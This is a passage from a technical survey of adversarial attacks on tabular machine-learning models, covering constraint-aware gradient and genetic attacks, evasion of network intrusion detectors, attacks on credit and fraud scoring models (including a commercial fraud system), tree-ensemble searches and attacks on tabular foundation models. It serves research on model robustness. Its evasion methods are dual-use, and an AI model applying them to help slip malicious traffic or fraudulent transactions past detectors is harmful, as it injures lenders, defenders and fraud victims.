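A row can have a valid value in every column and still describe something impossible. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) give the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each percentage is possible by itself, but an empty link cannot lead to another site, so the two percentages cannot add up to more than 100%.

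Computed columns cause the same problem in finance. Suppose the lender's table also held the applicant's yearly loan instalments, from 0 to 100,000, and the share of income they take up, from 0 to 1. The applicant in the loan row pays 10,000 a year out of an income of 50,000, a share of 0.2. A signed step with ε = 0.05 that raises income and lowers the other two gives an income of 75,000, instalments of 5,000 and a share of 0.15. All three values are in range, but the share should be 0.067, because 5,000 is 0.067 of 75,000. Clipping and rounding single columns cannot detect this inconsistency.

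Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the rules of a table into four types. Some rules specify which features the attacker cannot change, some set a feature's minimum and maximum, some fix its type, and the rest relate several features to each other. They write the relations in a small formal language of arithmetic and comparisons, joined by "and" and "or". A rule can also refer to the original row, for example to require that a value may rise but never fall. The web-address data have 14 relations, the intensive-care data 30 and the botnet traffic data 360.

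### Changing the row or changing the thing it describes

A classifier takes a row of features as input, but an attacker usually changes an object, such as a web page, a program or a stream of packets, from which software computes the row. Researchers call the set of possible rows the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. FGSM works in the feature space. Its output helps a real attacker only if some object would produce the altered row and still serve the attacker's purpose. For example, a phishing page that evades the detector but no longer resembles the bank's site is useless to the attacker.

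In the loan example, the attacked row had an approval probability of 0.525 after all its values were made valid. Nearly all of the gain came from raising income from 50,000 to 100,000 and age from 40 to 47. The applicant can type the higher numbers into a form, but if the lender takes age from an identity document and income from payslips, both go back to their original values. The other columns had already gone back to theirs, so the probability returns to its original 0.414.

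The default is the only feature the applicant can still change, and clearing it raises the probability to 0.599. The resulting row is the same whether the applicant got the record deleted by fraud, which is an attack, or paid the debt, in which case the approval may be correct.

A network intrusion detector typically reads a summary of each connection, with its duration, the number of packets and bytes, and rates computed from them. The attacker controls only the packets. Padding them with filler changes the byte count, the average packet size and the bytes per second together, in proportions the attacker can't choose. FGSM sets the direction of change for each of these columns separately, so the combined change may not be one the attacker can produce.

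Ben-Tov and colleagues know of no general technique for problem-space attacks. Researchers have built separate techniques for malicious PDFs, malware, phishing pages and traffic signs, and each required expert knowledge of its field. Feature-space attacks that obey the table's rules are a compromise, since the same program can run on any table whose rules someone can state.

### Signed steps on network traffic

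The most detailed evidence on how often FGSM violates constraints on features comes from intrusion detection. Merzouk's doctoral thesis, *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (2024), reprints a 2022 article written with three colleagues. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on each of three public datasets, after min–max scaling and one-hot encoding, and attacked only the malicious connections in the test data. They used an FGSM budget of 0.1 and did not clip the results of any of their attacks.

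| Dataset | Inputs after encoding | Malicious connections detected | Detected after FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 121 | 74.20% | 25.80% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 196 | 88.01% | 11.99% |
| CIDDS-001 | 35 | 99.52% | 0.47% |

In each line the two detection rates add up to 100%, apart from rounding. This happens when an attack reverses every prediction, so that the detector misses the connections it had caught and flags those it had missed. The reversal would follow if the software used the model's own prediction as the label y, as Kurakin and colleagues recommend. Merzouk reports that two other attacks, the basic iterative method and a saliency-map attack that changes only a few features, left the same detection rates as FGSM, and knows of no reason why. A simple explanation is that, with two classes, any attack that reverses every prediction must produce the same rate. So FGSM probably evaded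 detection on nearly every connection that the models had caught, and 25.80% understates its success on NSL-KDD.

The team then checked whether the altered connections could exist, using four criteria:

1. Every value lies within the range found in the original test data.
2. Binary features contain only 0 or 1.
3. A connection belongs to one category of each kind, so its protocol cannot be TCP and UDP at once.
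4. The values make sense together. A connection that uses SSH, a protocol for remote logins, cannot run over UDP.

Every FGSM example broke each of the first three criteria on all three datasets. One altered connection in CIDDS-001 had a duration of −22 seconds. In UNSW-NB15, a binary feature that records whether the source and destination have the same address and port had a value of 0.1. The table gives the share of altered connections in UNSW-NB15 that broke each criterion, for FGSM and the other attacks.

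| Attack | Inputs changed, on average | Out of range | Non-binary value | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 196 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic iterative method | 196 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 196 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | 16 | 99.55% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner, max norm | 23 | 93.15% | 93.38% | 48.83% |
| Carlini and Wagner, fewest features | 1.2 | 32.77% | 15.19% | 0.02% |
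| Saliency map | 2.2 | 6.52% | 68.32% | 68.32% |

The 100% figures for FGSM could hardly have been different, because an unclipped step of 0.1 always leaves a binary column at an invalid value. The experiment also doesn't show how many connections would still evade the detector after being repaired, which is the number that matters to an attacker.

Attacks that change few features break fewer rules, but they change those features more. For example, the Carlini and Wagner attack that minimises the number of changed features gave one connection a time-to-live of 474. This 8-bit counter, which limits how many network hops a packet may take, cannot exceed 255.

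Merzouk's team did not count violations of the fourth criterion, because nobody has written down all the relations between traffic features. They propose looking for these relations in the correlations between columns. They describe their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for a working attack. The team's earlier study, *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection*, found that a large proportion of adversarial examples were invalid and unlikely to lead to real attacks.

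### Attacks that an intruder could carry out

Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, write that traffic data differ from images because the features are of mixed types, depend on each other, and are partly outside the attacker's control. These differences made it unclear whether models of such data are harder to fool. They cite an experiment by Sheatsley in which attacks designed for constrained data produced misclassification rates above 95%. Their own attacks used evolutionary algorithms and a generative network instead of gradients, and caused high misclassification rates in most of the eleven kinds of model they tried.

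Some of the most damaging realistic attacks are crude and use no gradient. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) reviews 61 studies. In one of them, Apruzzese and colleagues added random amounts to three features of botnet connections: the bytes exchanged, the number of packets and the duration. An intruder can increase all three by sending filler and keeping the connection open. Three detectors caught 93% to 97% of the malicious connections before the change and 31% to 34% after it. But for the altered rows to describe possible connections, any column computed from these three features, such as bytes per second, has to change with them.

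In another reviewed study, a tool called Hydra changed the packet rate, the packet size and the amount of two-way traffic in a flood of connection requests. Detection fell from 100% to 0% for some classifiers, but the tool covers only that type of attack. FlowMerge combines a malicious connection with a real one from the class the attacker wants to imitate, by averaging or adding their features. It succeeded every time against a convolutional network, but its designers tested no other model and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of this one.

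Keeping an attack functional is easy to get wrong. IDSGAN, a generative network that disguises malicious traffic, was meant to alter only features that the attack doesn't depend on, and it cut the accuracy of several detectors from about 70% to 1%. But Alatwi and Morisset found that the attack does depend on two of the altered features.

A recent test shows how little the attacker may need to know. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, moved malicious connections part of the way towards the average harmless connection:

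x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

Here μ is the average of the harmless connections in the training data, and ε is the fraction of the distance to μ that a connection is moved, so it is not a max-norm budget. Of the 29 features, 23 could move. After each move, a program enforced a few rules, such as that packet counts be whole numbers and that retransmitted bytes not exceed total bytes. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For XGBoost, F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.619 at ε = 0.2, then rose to 0.820 at ε = 0.4 and fell again. Moving further towards harmless traffic evidently does not always help the attacker. The researchers caution that their rules exclude only obviously impossible connections, and that a real intruder may be unable to produce the ones they tested.

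### Penalties for broken rules

A natural repair to the signed step is to make broken rules costly during the attack. Constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD) turns every rule into a penalty, which is 0 when the row obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the row is from obeying it. For the web page, the rule that empty and external links together make up at most 100% can become

penalty = max(0, empty + external − 100)

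which is 20 for the impossible page. The attack then takes repeated steps that increase

loss − sum of all penalties

and pulls the row back inside the budget after each step, as PGD does.

The two parts of this sum can work against each other. In the row with an income of 75,000, instalments of 5,000 and a share of 0.15, the penalty is the gap between 0.15 and 0.067, or 0.083. Following the penalty's gradient downwards lowers the share, raises the instalments and lowers the income. The lower share helps the attacker, but the other two changes undo what the step has just done. The attack may then settle on a row that still breaks the rule slightly and is therefore invalid.

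C-PGD's step sizes also limit the attack. It divides its run into seven stages, starts with steps of a tenth of the budget, and makes them ten times smaller at each new stage, whether or not the attack is making progress. In a run of 70 steps, the first ten can together cover the whole budget, while the remaining sixty can cover only another 11% of it.

### Repairing the row at every step

Simonetto and colleagues suspected that these details limited C-PGD more than its reliance on gradients did. Their replacement, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), makes four changes.

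The first is a repair after every step. If a rule sets one feature equal to a formula of others, the attack overwrites that feature with the result. In the example, it sets the share to 5,000/75,000, or 0.067, which makes the row consistent again. The repair comes after the step that pulls the row back inside the budget, so it can push the row out again. Here the share has moved by 0.133 in total, with a budget of 0.05 per feature, so a fair test has to measure the distance again at the end. Rules that are inequalities get no repair and still depend on the penalty.

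The second change is an adaptive step size. The attack begins with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since then and the step size has not just changed. Third, each step keeps some momentum from the one before it:

xₖ₊₁ = Repair(Project(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)))

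where zₖ₊₁ is the point that an ordinary projected gradient step would reach. Finally, the attack runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget, in case everything near the original row turns out to be invalid.

CAPGD is fast but fails on some rows where a slower method succeeds. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates a population of altered rows, selecting at once for a wrong prediction, a small change and few broken rules. It needs only the model's output probabilities. The constrained adaptive attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed.

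The researchers tested all of these on four of the datasets described at the start, with five neural architectures for each. They allowed changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, which is too small to switch a one-hot feature from one category to another. They attacked only the class someone might want to escape, such as rejected loans, and counted an invalid row as a failed attack. The table shows the percentage of rows that the models still classified correctly, from the weakest to the strongest of the five architectures.

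| Dataset | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 92.5–94.4 | 88.5–93.3 | 10.9–72.6 | 17.5–58.2 | 8.9–58.0 |
| Credit requests | 66.4–69.5 | 66.4–69.5 | 0.2–55.5 | 0.8–55.4 | 0.0–53.6 |
| Botnet traffic | 95.1–97.8 | 95.1–97.8 | 95.1–97.8 | 0.0–95.3 | 0.0–95.3 |
| Intensive care | 72.3–79.7 | 71.5–77.5 | 10.2–65.1 | 13.9–68.8 | 5.3–63.8 |

Across all datasets and models, C-PGD found valid adversarial examples for only 132 rows, while CAPGD found them for all of those and about 6,600 more. Both attacks use gradients and the same penalties, so C-PGD's poor results are due more to weaknesses in the attack than to robustness in the models. Only CAPGD succeeded on 477 rows and only MOEVA succeeded on 953, so the two attacks complement each other.

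CAPGD took between 1 and 9 seconds per model and dataset, and MOEVA took between 48 and 165. CAA, which combines the two, saves time when CAPGD solves most rows. On one credit model, CAA took 10 seconds and MOEVA alone took 50. On the botnet traffic, CAPGD solved no rows, so CAA was slower than MOEVA alone. A search that works through valid rows one change at a time, like the one by Kireev and colleagues, took up to 10,472 seconds on the intensive-care data and did slightly better than CAA on only one model.

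The botnet data are the hardest for gradient attacks. Neither a larger budget nor more gradient steps made much difference, which suggests that the 360 relations between features are the obstacle. Running the genetic search for ten times as many rounds, however, reduced the accuracy of two more models to zero, so they had seemed robust only because the search was too short. The last two models, TabTransformer and STG, withstood the longer search.

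### Rules mined from the data

Someone has to write the rules for C-PGD and CAPGD, whereas CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, extracts its rules automatically from the training table. These rules are denial constraints, which come from database research. Each one lists conditions that must never all hold for a pair of rows. For example, one applicant can't have an earlier date of birth than another and also be younger.

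A program checks an altered row by pairing it with training rows and looking for forbidden combinations. With 5,000 constraints and about 39,000 training rows, that would take nearly 200 million checks per altered row. CaFA therefore ranks the constraints, keeps the best, and compares the altered row with only a few training rows for each. The program that mines the constraints allows exceptions of up to 1%, so that one faulty record does not eliminate a useful constraint.

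Mined rules can fail by rejecting real rows or by accepting impossible ones. The researchers measured both kinds of failure on a table of bank customers, using four relations identified by hand. One of these is that a customer the bank has never contacted must have "unknown" as the outcome of the last contact. The researchers altered real rows to break such a relation and counted how many of the altered rows the mined rules rejected.

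| Rule set | Number of rules | Real rows accepted | Broken rows rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |
| Valiant's rules | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |

Valiant's rules come from an older learning algorithm, and previous attacks had used them. They accept almost everything. Even the chosen set of denial constraints rejects about one real customer in eight. The four hand-made relations are also a problem. Two of them require students to be single and at most 35, and administrative staff to have a secondary education. These hold for almost every row of the table, but a married student of 40 is possible. Rules learned from data mix real limits with patterns that are only common among the people in it.

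The attack itself, TabPGD, is a repeated signed step adapted to tables:

1. Start from a random row within the budget that respects every column's type.
2. Compute the loss gradient and move each numerical feature by α·Rᵢ·sign(gᵢ), where Rᵢ is the feature's range.
3. Round whole-number features.
4. For each categorical feature, add the new slopes of its one-hot entries to a running total, and choose the category with the largest total.
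5. Clip every numerical feature to its range and to within ε·Rᵢ of its original value.
6. Stop if the model gets the row wrong; otherwise repeat, up to 100 times.

The budget was ε = 1/30 and the step size α was a hundredth of that. For the loan row, this budget allows changes of 2.4 years in age, 16,667 in income and 0.13 in the number of defaults. The best valid result is an age of 42, an income of 66,667 and one default, and the gradient favours keeping the mortgage and the salaried job. The approval probability is then 0.450, so the attack fails on this applicant. Each step changes age by only 0.024 years, so rounding to the nearest year after every step would undo it. A program therefore has to round in the direction of the step or carry the fraction forward.

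The budget doesn't limit changes to categories or the number of columns changed. An optional extension therefore runs TabPGD repeatedly and, after each run, freezes the feature that contributed least, measured by its slope times its change. This cut the number of altered features by up to half. Successful valid rows then differed from the originals in 15% to 30% of their features.

In the last stage, CaFA projects the row onto the mined rules. It uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and lets it change only a few features. CaFA selects the features that the fewest rules restrict, and searches for the smallest number that makes a solution possible, up to half of all features. The solver doesn't take the classifier into account, so the classifier may assign the repaired row to its correct class again.

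Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on datasets of phishing pages (10 features), bank customers (11) and census records (13). An attack counted as successful if the model misclassified the row and the row obeyed the mined rules. Against ordinary neural networks, CaFA had the highest success rate on every dataset, ahead of PGD, C-PGD and MOEVA, and it ran about as fast as PGD. Against TabNet, MOEVA did better than CaFA on two datasets when neither attack had access to the rules. The comparison left out CAPGD and CAA. It also favours CaFA somewhat, because CaFA's solver enforces the same rules that were used to judge validity.

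### Do such rules make a model safer?

Sheatsley and colleagues were the first to combine Valiant's rules with attacks on tabular data. They reported that few attacked rows were both valid and misclassified, and concluded that a dataset's rules make its models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test on the phishing data with the same kind of rules and disagreed. The table gives the share of rows that were both valid and misclassified, first for attacks that used the rules and then for the same attacks without them.

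| Attack | With the rules | Without the rules |
|---|---|---|
| TabPGD with projection (CaFA) | 87.6% | 77.7% |
| PGD, tuned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 67.1% | 3.3% |
| Sheatsley's PGD, rebuilt by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 32.4% | 2.8% |
| Sheatsley's two attacks, as first reported | At most 60.0% | Not reported |

Sheatsley and colleagues must be right in one sense, because rules only remove options from an attacker, so no model can be easier to fool with valid rows than with arbitrary ones. The amount of protection has to be measured, and a weak attack makes it look larger than it is. On the phishing data, most of the apparent protection disappeared when the attack scaled its steps to each feature and altered fewer features during projection. Sheatsley's code was not public, and attacks that should be similar gave 60.0% and 32.4%, so the results depend heavily on the implementation.

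The 87.6% success rate does not prove that the attack would work within the limits of real web pages, because Valiant's rules are lax. On the bank data, they accepted 92% of the deliberately broken rows.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 phishing pages recently reported by users, all of which their model had detected, and tried to edit each page's address and code by hand to match an altered row. Six of the pages then evaded the model while looking the same as before. The sample is small, but this is the only result here that ends with a working object. The mined rules didn't contribute to it. The version of the attack that only kept the number of altered features low did at least as well without them, since the mining program had missed the subtler relations between kinds of link. Changing few features probably works so well because the original row obeys every rule, and a change can only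 break the rules that mention the changed feature.

The botnet results of Simonetto and colleagues suggest that protection from attack depends on the model as well as on the relations between features. All five models faced the same 360 relations and the same attack, but TabNet ended with an accuracy of 0% and TabTransformer with 95.3%.

### Searching among plausible rows

Another approach replaces explicit rules with a generative model that learns what rows normally look like. He and colleagues use such a model in their attack, which alters a row in compressed form. This is an on-manifold attack, where the manifold is the region of the feature space in which real rows lie. Researchers first developed such attacks for images.

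With z for the compressed row and δ for the change to it, the attack minimises

λ · max(f_y − max f_i + κ, 0) + ‖δ‖²

Here f_y is the classifier's score for the correct class on the decoded row, max f_i is the highest score among the other classes, and κ is the margin by which a wrong class should win. The first term reaches 0 once a wrong class wins by κ, and the second keeps the change small. The decoder has learned that certain values occur together, so a change in one column tends to change related columns too.

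He and colleagues measure the in-distribution success rate, the proportion of adversarial examples that remain statistically indistinguishable from the original data. In tests on six datasets and three types of model, their method produced far fewer outliers than FGSM and PGD. They also found that the method needs enough training data.

The approach has two inherent limitations. A decoder that estimates numbers satisfies an exact relation only approximately, so a share of income may come out as 0.19 where the other columns imply 0.2. And the penalty applies to the compressed row, so it doesn't directly limit how far any column of the original row moves. Even with δ = 0, an imperfect decoder returns a slightly different applicant.

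A row can be plausible even if an applicant cannot achieve it. A 55-year-old with an income of 90,000 and no defaults is an ordinary row in a lender's table, but a 40-year-old earning 50,000 cannot come to fit that description before the application is due.

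## Decision trees and other models without a usable gradient

FGSM and its variants that add repairs or penalties use the gradient of the loss at a row. A tree model's output is flat between thresholds, so its gradient there is zero and gives these attacks no direction to follow. Boosted trees nevertheless remain strong and widely used on tables in healthcare and finance, according to *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026).

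### A tree with two splits

Suppose the lender replaces its logistic regression with a single decision tree. The tree first tests whether the applicant has any past defaults, using a threshold of 0.5 defaults, or 0.125 after scaling. Applicants without defaults get an approval probability of 0.8. For the others, the tree tests whether income is above 60,000, and the probability is 0.6 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. The applicant in the loan row has one default and an income of 50,000, so the lender again correctly rejects the application.

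| Income | Scaled income | Approval probability | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 59,000 | 0.118 | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.223 | Undefined |
| 61,000 | 0.122 | 0.6 | 0.916 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.916 | 0 |

The slopes for the other features are also zero at the loan row, so FGSM returns the row unchanged, however large ε is. Yet the tree is easier to fool than the logistic regression. Raising income by slightly more than 10,000, or 0.02 after scaling, gets the loan approved, whereas the logistic regression changed its decision only at ε = 0.037. Someone who tested the tree only with FGSM would record an attack success rate of 0% and might wrongly conclude that the tree is robust.

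Adding trees doesn't help the attacker. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 thresholds each has up to 15,000 jumps. The flat stretches between jumps are shorter, but the slope on each is still zero.

### Borrowing a gradient from another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the step on a substitute model that has a gradient. Suppose the substitute is the lender's old logistic regression. At ε = 0.1, its signed step raises income to 100,000 and lowers scaled defaults from 0.25 to 0.15. The tree still treats the applicant as having a default, but the higher income is enough for it to approve the loan. At ε = 0.03, income rises to 65,000 and the tree approves the loan even though the substitute still rejects it. The substitute only has to give the right direction for a feature that the tree uses.

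Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, were the first to compare transfer across many types of model. They trained a neural network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST digits, computed adversarial examples against each model, and counted how many fooled the others. The decision tree was the easiest to fool, with error rates from 47.2% to 89.3% depending on the source model. It misclassified 87.4% of the examples that FGSM produced from the logistic regression at ε = 0.25. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates from 0.8% to 38.3%.

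All of these models had learned from the same 50,000 images. An attacker without the training data can build a substitute by querying the target, and Papernot and colleagues used signed steps for this too:

1. Label 100 images by submitting them to the target model, and train a substitute on them.
2. Move each image a small signed step in the direction that most changes the substitute's output for its label.
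3. Submit the new images to the target, add them to the training set with the labels that come back, and retrain the substitute.
4. Repeat. The training set doubles each time, so three rounds take 800 queries.

With 800 queries and a logistic regression as the substitute, FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.2% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.9% of the time. These results are weak evidence about trees, because Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression and Google did not disclose its method. When the researchers used a refined version of the procedure to copy their own models with a neural network, the copy gave the same label as the original on 77% to 83% of test digits for four types of model, but on only 48.6% for the decision tree.

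A more recent test on tabular data had much better substitutes. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, trained XGBoost on two network traffic datasets, then trained a small neural network to reproduce its output probabilities. The two models agreed on 98% to 99% of unaltered rows, partly because the task was easy (all the original models were almost perfectly accurate) and partly because probabilities carry more information than labels. The attacker must see those probabilities but needs no access to the trees. The attack took 50 signed gradient steps with momentum on the substitute, then used the altered rows against XGBoost.

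The researchers also measured the effect of random noise. If any change of a certain size fools a model, a high success rate is little evidence that the attacker chose a good direction. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from household devices, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions at a budget of half a standard deviation per feature, while random noise changed 26.1%. The gap was widest at a budget of 0.1, where the attack was ahead by 52 percentage points. On the other dataset, CIC-IDS2017, the largest gap was 38.5 points.

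The comparison slightly favors the attack. The researchers drew each random change uniformly between −ε and ε, so its average size is half the budget, while signed steps push many features to the limit. Noise that moved every feature by the full ε in a random direction would have been a stricter control. The attack also ignored the rules of network traffic and treated every feature as changeable, so these rates describe the model rather than what an intruder could do.

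### Attacks that use only the model's outputs

An attacker who can query the real model can skip the substitute. One option is to estimate each slope by changing a feature slightly in both directions and comparing the outputs f:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) is an image attack that works this way, changing a few features at a time. On a tree, the result depends heavily on the size of the nudge h. For the loan row's income, the estimate is zero for any h up to 0.02. With h = 0.03, the attacker compares approval probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 and gets a slope of 6.7. This is the average rise across the threshold, which is more useful here than the true slope.

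The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump need only the predicted class. They start from a row that already gets the decision the attacker wants and move it towards the original row for as long as the decision holds. Suppose the attacker knows that the tree would approve the applicant with an income of 90,000 instead of 50,000. The tree also approves the midpoint, 70,000. It rejects the next midpoint, 60,000, and approves the one after that, 65,000. Seven queries locate the threshold to within about 300. With several features, the search also needs a direction to move along the boundary, and it can get stuck in the many corners of a tree ensemble's boundary.

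### Fraud detection and the decision threshold

These query attacks all failed when researchers first tried them on a realistic credit model. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) trained XGBoost on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applications of which 300 are bad risks. The model outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. Because risky cases are the minority, the scores tend to be low, and rejecting only applications that scored above 0.5 caught just 38.1% of the bad loans in the validation data. The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.192, which caught 95.2% but reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 60.0%.

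The standard versions of ZOO, Boundary and HopSkipJump assume a threshold of 0.5. One application in the test had a risk score of 0.275, so the lender rejects it, but the attack software counts it as already accepted and stops. ZOO's loss contains the same assumption. For an application with risk score p, it is

max(log p − log(1 − p), 0)

which is zero whenever p is at most 0.5. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with

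max(p − τ, 0)

where τ is the lender's actual threshold. For the application in question, the old loss is 0 and the new one is 0.083, so the attack has something to reduce. They also made the other two attacks use τ whenever they check whether a row has succeeded. Against the 82 risky applications that the model had caught in the test data, the success rate of all three attacks rose from 0% to 100%.

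The threshold matters for signed steps on differentiable models too. Some software uses the model's own prediction as the label y, choosing whichever class has a probability above 0.5. For a risk score of 0.275, the label is "accept". The step then raises the loss for "accept", which raises the risk score and moves the applicant further from a loan.

Next, the researchers made the altered applications realistic. With only the threshold corrected, 87.0% of the values from HopSkipJump were illegal for their column, compared with 47.6% for Boundary and 1.6% for ZOO. The researchers then rounded integers, restored one-hot groups and reset negative amounts after every change, which removed all the illegal values without lowering the success rate. They also barred changes to four columns that an applicant cannot edit, such as age and credit history, and all three attacks still succeeded every time.

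Finally, they changed the distance measure to penalize changes more heavily in columns that a human reviewer would probably check. This cut the Boundary attack's changes to those columns from 592 to 214 over the 82 applications, or from about seven to under three per application. ZOO made only 159 such changes even without the new measure. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127.

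Cartella and colleagues also attacked a commercial fraud detection system, which they do not describe for confidentiality reasons. They built 44 altered fraudulent transactions on a substitute model and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction and accepted 6 (13.6%) without a human check. With so few attempts, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The drop from 100% on the model attacked directly to 13.6% on a different one is a reason for caution about the first figure, although even 13.6% could be profitable for a fraudster.

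### Searching the thresholds directly

An attacker who has the trees themselves can read the thresholds directly. For a single tree, Papernot and colleagues start at the leaf where the row ends up, move up one branch at a time, and look on the other side of each branch for a leaf with a different class. They then change only the features tested on the way to that leaf. On the two-split tree, the neighbouring leaf requires an income above 60,000, so the attack raises income to just over that amount. On MNIST, the total change to the input was about a tenth as large as FGSM's against other models.

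An ensemble is harder because one row has to satisfy many trees at once. The exact values of the features don't matter, only which side of each threshold they lie on, so the attacker has to search a finite but enormous number of combinations. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write this search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. It has one such variable for each threshold and one variable for each leaf, with constraints that:

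- the answers to different thresholds on the same feature agree, so that an income below 40,000 is also below 60,000;
- each tree ends at exactly one leaf, the one that the thresholds imply;
- the leaf scores add up to the wrong class.

A solver then finds the smallest change that meets all of these constraints. The attacker can also add the table's rules as constraints. For a one-hot group, one equation ensures that exactly one entry is above 0.5.

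Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any row the wanted class is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. Ensembles trained in practice are often easier than the worst case. Using 100 handwritten 2s and 6s that every model had classified correctly, they compared 1,000 boosted trees and a random forest of 80 trees with linear models, a neural network and other classifiers. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, but the smallest changes were enough to fool them under all four measures of size, including the max norm. The search on the neural network used gradient descent and may have missed smaller changes, so that network may be somewhat less robust than it looks. But the search was exact for both the linear models and the trees, and the linear models withstood larger changes.

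The exact search can be slow, so *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a faster attack. A row ends up at one leaf in each tree, and the list of these leaves determines the prediction. The attack starts from a row that the ensemble already gets wrong, considers the lists that differ from the current one in a single tree, and moves to the one closest to the original row that still gives the wrong class. It stops when no such move brings the row closer. For an ensemble with 200 trees for each of the ten MNIST digits, the table compares the largest change the attack makes to any pixel with the smallest value possible.

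| Attack | What the attacker needs | Size of change, relative to the minimum | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | All the trees | 1 | 375 s |
| Zhang and colleagues | All the trees | 2.07 | 0.24 s |
| Cube | Model outputs | 4 | 4.42 s |
| HopSkipJump | Predicted class | 8.36 | 1.8 s |
| SignOPT | Predicted class | 13.93 | 3.7 s |

The query attack HopSkipJump found changes more than eight times as large as necessary. A tree ensemble that withstands a query attack at some budget may therefore still fail against an attacker who has a copy of the model.

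### Pretrained models that read the training table

TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks, so unlike boosted trees they have a usable gradient. They read a set of labelled rows, called the context, along with the row to classify. An attacker can keep the context fixed and backpropagate to the row to classify, so FGSM runs on them as it does on any other neural network.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests TabPFNv2 and TabICL against stronger attacks. The researchers gave the models contexts of up to 10,000 rows and assumed that the attacker could read both the weights and the context. They attacked with CAPGD, which repairs the row after each gradient step, and with CAA, which adds a genetic search where CAPGD fails. The budget was ε = 0.5, as in the original tests of CAA. They used the credit requests (the LCLD dataset), the web addresses and the intensive-care records,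 but left out the botnet and malware tables, which have too many features for these models. Every altered row had to obey the rules of its table, which for the credit requests include 9 relations between features.

The table gives robust accuracy, the share of rows from the class under attack that the model still classifies correctly. Each cell shows the accuracy with no attack, under CAPGD and under CAA. Of the neural networks, STG withstood CAA best on all three datasets.

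| Model | Credit requests | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 22.4 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 47.6 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 49.2 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 18.5 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 82.9 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 38.2 / 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / – / 10.3 | 97.4 / – / 16.3 | 80.4 / – / 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / – / 27.5 | 95.9 / – / 48.3 | 49.3 / – / 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 / 56.1 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 71.5 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 64.2 / 63.6 |

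The paper's introduction gives TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on credit requests as 8.5% in one place and 9.9% in another, but the figure in the results tables is 9.0%.

CAPGD has no result for the tree models because it needs a gradient. XGBoost was still about as vulnerable as the pretrained models on credit requests, and more vulnerable on web addresses. CAPGD can also fail on a model that has a gradient. On web addresses it barely affected TabICL, while the genetic search found valid attacks on most rows. The robust accuracy reported under CAA for web addresses is probably still too high, since running the genetic search for 200 rounds instead of 50 cut it by more than half for both pretrained models.

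The researchers then ran the altered rows from each model through all the others. The next table shows the robust accuracy of the two tree models and, for comparison, the best of five specialised neural networks.

| Data | Target | CAA on the target itself | Rows from TabPFNv2 | Rows from TabICL | Rows from the best specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Random forest | 27.5 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 6.5 |
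| Credit | XGBoost | 10.3 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 |
| Web | Random forest | 48.3 | 82.2 | 86.5 | 76.3 |
| Web | XGBoost | 16.3 | 53.1 | 61.3 | 46.6 |
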